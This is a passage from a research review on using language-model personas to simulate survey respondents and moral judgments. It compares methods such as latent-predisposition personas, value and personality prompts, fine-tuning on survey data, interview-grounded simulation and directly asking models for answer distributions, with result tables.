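- Political engagement, which is high for 25% of personas, medium for 35% and low for 40%.
- The importance of six values, such as tradition, security and personal success.
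- A position on each topic relative to the persona's own party, from "noticeably more liberal" to "noticeably more conservative".

Highly engaged personas never depart from their party. Those with medium engagement depart on about half the topics, mostly by a little, and those with low engagement depart on about 80%. For example, one persona, a strong Democrat in his thirties who rarely follows politics, is somewhat more conservative than other Democrats on climate policy and noticeably more liberal on regulating banks. These departures stay the same whenever the model answers as this persona.

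After the model has answered, sharpening lowers the temperature to 0.15 so that each persona answers consistently. Calibration then shifts the simulated answers for each question and party along the scale until their distribution matches the published totals from a real survey. It keeps the personas in order, so the Democrat most opposed to a tax remains the most opposed.

After calibration, each party's average and spread on each question are correct because they come from the human data. The personas can only add information about how a person's opinions on different questions are related.

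### Noise that looks like diversity

Raising the temperature, telling the model to be diverse and adding backstories can all make simulated opinions look less tightly linked. On Qwen, these changes did so mainly by making each persona answer more randomly. If the answers to two questions are equally reliable, then

observed correlation = correlation between stable views × reliability

Reliability here is the correlation between a person's answers to the same question on two occasions. In an invented example, people's stable views on two issues correlate at 0.30 and their answers have a reliability of 0.7, so the observed correlation is 0.21. Personas whose stable views correlate at 0.60 would produce the same 0.21 if their reliability were only 0.35. The simulation would seem to match people because the personas' low reliability offsets the excessive correlation between their views.

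None of the three changes gives the model a lasting basis for distinguishing two similar personas. A higher temperature flattens the answer probabilities of every persona. The diversity instruction states that people often hold mixed views, but it doesn't specify where a given persona disagrees with the party. The life stories add personal detail, but the model wrote them from the same demographic profile and was told to leave out political issues.

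The table shows results for Qwen on the policy survey after calibration. Reliability and the correlation between topics are relative to the values for people, who were retested after ten days. Bang and colleagues calculated the correlation error by taking the difference between the simulated and human correlation for every pair of questions, adding the squares of these differences, and taking the square root of the sum. The last column shows the error after sharpening had brought reliability close to the human level.

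| Personas | Reliability | Correlation between topics | Correlation error | Error with consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 0.52 | 1.21 | 1.65 | 2.54 |
| Higher temperature | 0.34 | 0.86 | 1.48 | – |
| Diversity instruction | 0.44 | 1.06 | 1.52 | 2.24 |
| Short first-person backstory | 0.33 | 0.86 | 1.51 | 2.51 |
| Life story | 0.43 | 1.02 | 1.46 | 2.29 |
| Latent-Predisposition Personas | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
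| Second human sample | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The life stories have the lowest correlation error, at 1.46, but they are less than half as reliable as people, and their advantage disappears once the personas have to answer consistently. The noise would also mislead a researcher who simulated the same people twice. Over ten days, 8.1% of real answers crossed the midpoint of the scale. The figure was 7.4% with the new personas but 15–18% with the other methods on Qwen, which would look like a large change of opinion.

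Gemma's answers were already consistent, so the same three changes added less noise but still left the correlations between topics about 1.7 to 2 times too strong. Before calibration, the diversity instruction also made members of each party more alike in every model and survey, probably because it moved everyone towards the middle of the scale.

### What the personas predict after calibration

To remove the advantage that noise gives, Bang and colleagues compared the methods at 90% of human reliability. The last column of this table shows the error of their baseline, which uses no language model and draws at random from each party's real answers.

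| Survey and model | Second human sample | Latent-Predisposition Personas | Best other persona | No language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy questions, Qwen | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.15 | 1.97 |
| Policy questions, Gemma | 1.10 | 1.70 | 2.16 | 1.97 |
| GSS, Qwen | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.36 | 1.29 |
| GSS, Gemma | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.39 | 1.29 |
| Federal spending, Qwen | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Federal spending, Gemma | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

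The new personas have the lowest error of any simulation in all six rows, but their error is always well above that of a second human sample. On the policy questions, an error of 1.65 means a simulated correlation is typically off by about 0.17, compared with 0.12 between two samples of people.

The personas therefore predict something that the party's real answers don't contain. Compared with random drawing, they remove between 31% and 60% of the error above the human floor. In four of the six rows, the best other persona does worse than random drawing. However, random drawing is exempt from the reliability requirement, and several of the noisier personas on Qwen also do better than random drawing.

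The language model's contribution to this prediction varies. In one control, Bang and colleagues left the departures out of the prompt and applied them as numerical shifts to the answers of ordinary demographic personas. On the policy questions, this achieved about 90% of the improvement on Qwen but only 6% on Gemma. Most of Qwen's gain therefore came from giving each person stable random differences, which hardly requires a language model.

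The method also has practical limits. GPT-6.1-Sol, which had the worst problem, benefited least clearly. The version Bang and colleagues used did not provide token probabilities, so they could not sharpen its answers. With party-level calibration, its error was higher with the new personas (2.22) than with the simple diversity instruction (1.91), because the model applied each departure to every question on the topic. The prompt also has to name every topic. When it gave departures for only three of the five policy topics, opinions on the other two were as over-correlated as before.

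The personas' reactions to new information also remained exaggerated. News stories shifted real people's views on spending by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. They shifted Qwen's demographic personas by 0.64 and its new personas by 0.39 to 0.48.

All three surveys come from the United States, where party divides people more than anything else does. A version for moral judgments would need to use something else, such as departures from the typical view of one's religion, and would need human data on how often believers depart from that view. Because the departures are random, the personas could not show why some Catholics accept assisted dying.

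### What other remedies need

The other remedies differ in how much they require from real people and in which failure they address.

| Remedy | What it needs | Main failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Life stories from a base model | A base model and the respondents' demographics | Stereotyped, uniform members |
| Personality scores | A personality test for each respondent | Too little spread |
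| Descriptions of values | Each respondent's answers about their values | Wrong national averages |
| Training on surveys | An open model and thousands of questions answered by each group | Wrong distribution of a group's answers |
| Interviews | About two hours with each respondent | Wrong answers for individuals |
| Asking for the distribution | Only a different prompt | Too little spread |

### Life stories from base models

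In the dissertation *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) argues that much of the reported failure of simulation comes from telling an instruction-tuned assistant to play a role. Kang proposes instead using base models, whose answers instruction tuning has not yet narrowed.

In Kang's method, the base model first writes thousands of life stories in response to an open prompt such as "Tell me about yourself". The researcher estimates the likely traits of each story's author and matches each real respondent to a suitable story. The score for a match is the product of the probabilities that the story's author has each of the respondent's traits. If a story's author has a 0.9 probability of being a woman, 0.8 of being over 65 and 0.5 of being a Republican, the story's score for a Republican woman over 65 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The model then answers the survey as a continuation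 of the matched story.

Kang reports that this method reproduces the distribution of answers to Pew surveys better than earlier persona methods, including for under-represented groups. When given longer, interview-style stories, the models also reproduced partisan asymmetries in moral judgment. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the models got each party's average and spread right.

Bang and colleagues also tested matched life stories, with less favourable results. On the policy questions, reliability was about 60% of the human level in both open models. But this was not a fair test of Kang's argument, because both models were instruction-tuned. When they were prompted to talk about themselves, their output described an AI, so the researchers had to ask for the voice of a random American adult.

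The method needs no survey answers from the group, so it suits new questions. It is less clear whether the stories add anything when the group's real answers are available. In Bang and colleagues' test, the calibrated stories had a lower correlation error than random drawing on the policy questions, but they did no better on federal spending with Gemma.

### Values and personality

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) built personas from real answers to the World Values Survey. It used the questions behind a well-known map of cultural differences, which places people between traditional and secular values and between a concern with survival and a concern with self-expression. A language model turned each respondent's answers into short descriptions, which served as the persona. Twelve models then answered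 35 other questions from the survey for ten countries or territories, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and the United Kingdom.

For most combinations of model and country, value personas predicted the national average more accurately than country labels or demographic personas did. The gains were largest in countries that the other prompts represented badly, such as Ghana. Written descriptions also worked better than listing the person's survey answers as examples. Four of the 35 questions were moral ones, about whether tax evasion, bribery, divorce and suicide are justifiable, but the published averages cover all 35.

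The answers still varied much less than people's. Raising the temperature would widen them but also shift the average, so Abels and colleagues added a correction:

q(k) ∝ p(k)^(1/T) × e^(βk)

p(k) is the model's probability for answer k, T is the temperature, and β is chosen to keep the average unchanged. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 2%, 95%, 2%, 0.5% and 0.5% to the five answers on a scale. The average is 2.03 and the standard deviation is 0.32. A temperature of 2 raises the standard deviation to 0.89 but moves the average to 2.25. With the β correction, the average returns to 2.03 and the standard deviation is 0.70.

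Abels and colleagues chose the temperature for each question from human answers to the other questions, which brought the spread of answers much closer to the human spread. But the correction spreads out each persona's own answer probabilities, so it adds the kind of noise that Bang and colleagues warn about. It can repair the distribution of answers to a single question without showing which people hold the unusual views.

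This method predicts answers to questions that were not used to build the personas. However, Abels and colleagues compared their prompts only with other prompts, so it is unclear whether a simple regression on the same value questions would do as well. Some of the predictions may also be easy. For example, the cultural map covers attitudes to religion, and several test questions are about religious belief and practice.

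Stojanov (2026), in *Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?*, added personality to the personas instead of values. GPT-4o simulated 177 real participants on 91 psychological measures, first from their demographics alone and then with their Big Five personality scores as well. The personality scores greatly reduced the shortage of variation in the simulated answers, but they improved the averages only slightly and the match with individual participants modestly. Much of the restored variation therefore did not match the actual differences between participants.

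### Training on surveys

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) changed the model instead of the prompt. They trained four open models from 2023 and 2024 on how American subgroups had answered 3,229 Pew questions. The training rewards matching the full distribution of a group's answers, so it targets both wrong averages and missing variation. Skobelev and colleagues used a similar method to restore the spread of survey answers.

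The models then predicted the answers of 22 groups to new questions. For Llama 3 70B, the distance from the human answers on other Pew questions fell from 0.138 with the best prompt to 0.094 after training, compared with a human floor of 0.031. On the GSS, which a different organisation runs, it fell from 0.160 to 0.096, with a floor of 0.033. Training removed 41% of the error above the human floor on the Pew questions and 50% on the GSS. These results concern public opinion in general.

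The trained models clearly predict more than the answers they learned from, since the test questions were new, but it is less certain what they learned about groups. The results are averaged over all groups, so a model could improve by learning what Americans in general think, without getting better at telling one group from another. Suh and colleagues did not include a baseline that gave every group the national distribution, which would have distinguished these two kinds of improvement. Training also may not teach a model how opinions correlate with one another. Bang and colleagues cite a study in which neither persona prompts nor training reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey.

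### Interviews, and a direct test of what simulation adds

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest test of whether a simulation adds anything to real answers. In the 2026 revision, an AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. The participants also took surveys twice, two weeks apart. Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted each person's answers to 150 GSS questions from different kinds of information.

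The table also includes methods that learned from other participants' answers to the same questions. The last column places each result on a scale where 0% is the result of predicting the most common answer for everyone and 100% is people's agreement with their own earlier answers.

| Method | Used others' answers to the same question | Correct answers | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | Yes | 59.3% | 0% |
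| Claude, demographics | No | 60.4% | 5% |
| Trained Qwen3.5-27B, demographics | Yes | 62.2% | 14% |
| Claude, survey answers | No | 69.3% | 50% |
| Claude, interview | No | 69.4% | 50% |
| Decision trees, demographics and survey answers | Yes | 72.6% | 66% |
| Claude, interview and survey answers | No | 72.8% | 67% |
| Trained Qwen3.5-27B, interview and survey answers | Yes | 75.2% | 79% |
| The same people two weeks later | – | 79.5% | 100% |

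Claude with a demographic profile predicted people's answers correctly only slightly more often than a researcher could by guessing the most common answer for everyone, though that guess requires already having the sample's answers. Even training on the real answers helped little when the model had only demographics.

Interviews and survey answers helped much more. Given both, Claude matched the decision trees without seeing anyone's answers to the target question, which makes this kind of simulation useful for questions nobody has asked yet. If answers from other people are available, the trees do about as well and cost far less. The trained Qwen model beat the trees by 2.6 points, but the extra accuracy may come from the interviews, which the trees did not have.

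The richer information also reduced distortions at the group level. Compared with demographic personas, interviews and surveys together closed 57% of the gap in the spread of answers and 60% of the gap in the correlations between questions. The richer information did not help with games in which people decided how to share or risk real money. The average error was 0.29 with the richer information and 0.27 with demographics, while people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. These games are closer to moral conduct than most survey questions, so better predictions of people's opinions may not mean better predictions of how they treat each other.

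### A Norwegian persona and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Few of these remedies have been tested individually on moral judgment. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* gave the questionnaire to six open models in Norwegian and compared their answers with those of 1,282 Norwegian respondents. Only three of the models passed the questionnaire's attention check in the standard format. The other three had average scores close to the human ones only because they gave similar answers to every question.

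The main persona described an adult Norwegian survey respondent who lives in a Nordic welfare state and has a moderate moral outlook typical of the country. The study measured the squared distance between a model's five scores (x) and the Norwegian averages (μ), adjusted for how much the Norwegians' scores vary and correlate (Σ):

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The persona reduced d² by 44% for Gemma 4 (from 3.65 to 2.05), 62% for Qwen3-14B (from 6.26 to 2.37) and 77% for Qwen3-8B (from 11.59 to 2.69).

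The formula scales distances by the variation among the Norwegians, so their own average d² is 5, one for each moral concern. Even without a persona, Gemma 4 was therefore closer to the national average than a typical Norwegian is. But a d² of 2.05 is poor for an estimate of that average, because the average of a second sample of just 100 Norwegians would usually have a d² below 0.2.

The test also can't show that the model used any knowledge of Norway. Gemma 4 had rated care and fairness about six points too high, and an instruction to be moderate could lower such scores for any country. A persona from another country would have been a useful control. The model's estimates are also less accurate than the Norwegian averages, so they don't help anyone who already has those averages. The test did not examine how much Norwegians differ from each other.

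Other personas described a person's moral priorities directly, either protecting individuals or preserving loyalty, authority and tradition. They moved the scores strongly in the intended directions in the three attentive models. The researchers also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the internal activity of one layer of the network, but it did not isolate single concerns. Pushing Gemma 4 towards loyalty raised its loyalty score by 5.7 points, but it also raised authority by 8.4 and purity by 5.9. Pushing it towards betrayal also raised loyalty slightly, yet cut d² from 5.42 to 1.87 by making the profile flatter. A lower d² is therefore not good evidence that a method has captured Norwegian morality.

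### Asking for the range of moral ratings

The simplest remedy is to ask the model how much people disagree. Dillion and colleagues tested this in June 2026 on their 144 moral scenarios. They compared 500 repeated answers from the model with its answers to several direct questions about the human ratings. In one version they asked for the share of people choosing each rating, and in another they asked for the average and standard deviation, from which they built a bell-shaped distribution.

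The table shows the earth mover's distance from the human ratings, in points on the scale from −4 to 4.

| Model | Repeated answers | Average and standard deviation | Stated shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.43 | 0.72 | 1.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.18 | 0.79 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 1.16 | 1.02 | 1.92 |

Asking for the average and standard deviation reduced the error in every model, but asking for percentages worked well only in GPT-5. Qwen gave usable percentages for just 81 of the scenarios. These results qualify the earlier finding from opinion surveys that asking for percentages is best.

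Part of the improvement may come from a change in the question. With the repeated prompt, the model rated how ethical each act was, while with the direct prompts it estimated how people would rate it. A second test avoided this problem by having the model answer the repeated prompt as a randomly chosen participant. The test used 36 questions about family and gender roles from a survey in 32 countries, and the direct prompts again did much better.

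The second test also included demographic personas. Llama 3.3 70B answered as 500 real participants from each country, based on their sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and whether they lived in a town. For all countries combined, the average error was 0.90 points with repeated answers, 0.60 with personas and 0.47 with a stated average and standard deviation. A mixture of the stated shares and the bell-shaped distribution had an average error of 0.44. This mixture was the best method in 26 of the 32 countries, while personas were best in two.

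The personas' answers correlated at 0.28 with those of the individual participants they were matched to. Even this figure probably overstates how well the model distinguished people, because it also reflects differences between questions.

A direct estimate can help researchers decide where to collect human ratings, but it has little use once those ratings are available. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation correlated at 0.53 with the human values, so it could partly identify the scenarios that divide people. However, its stated confidence in its ratings was unrelated to their accuracy. Dillion and colleagues asked only about whole populations, so it is still unclear whether a model can estimate the range of moral judgments within a smaller group, such as very religious Americans.
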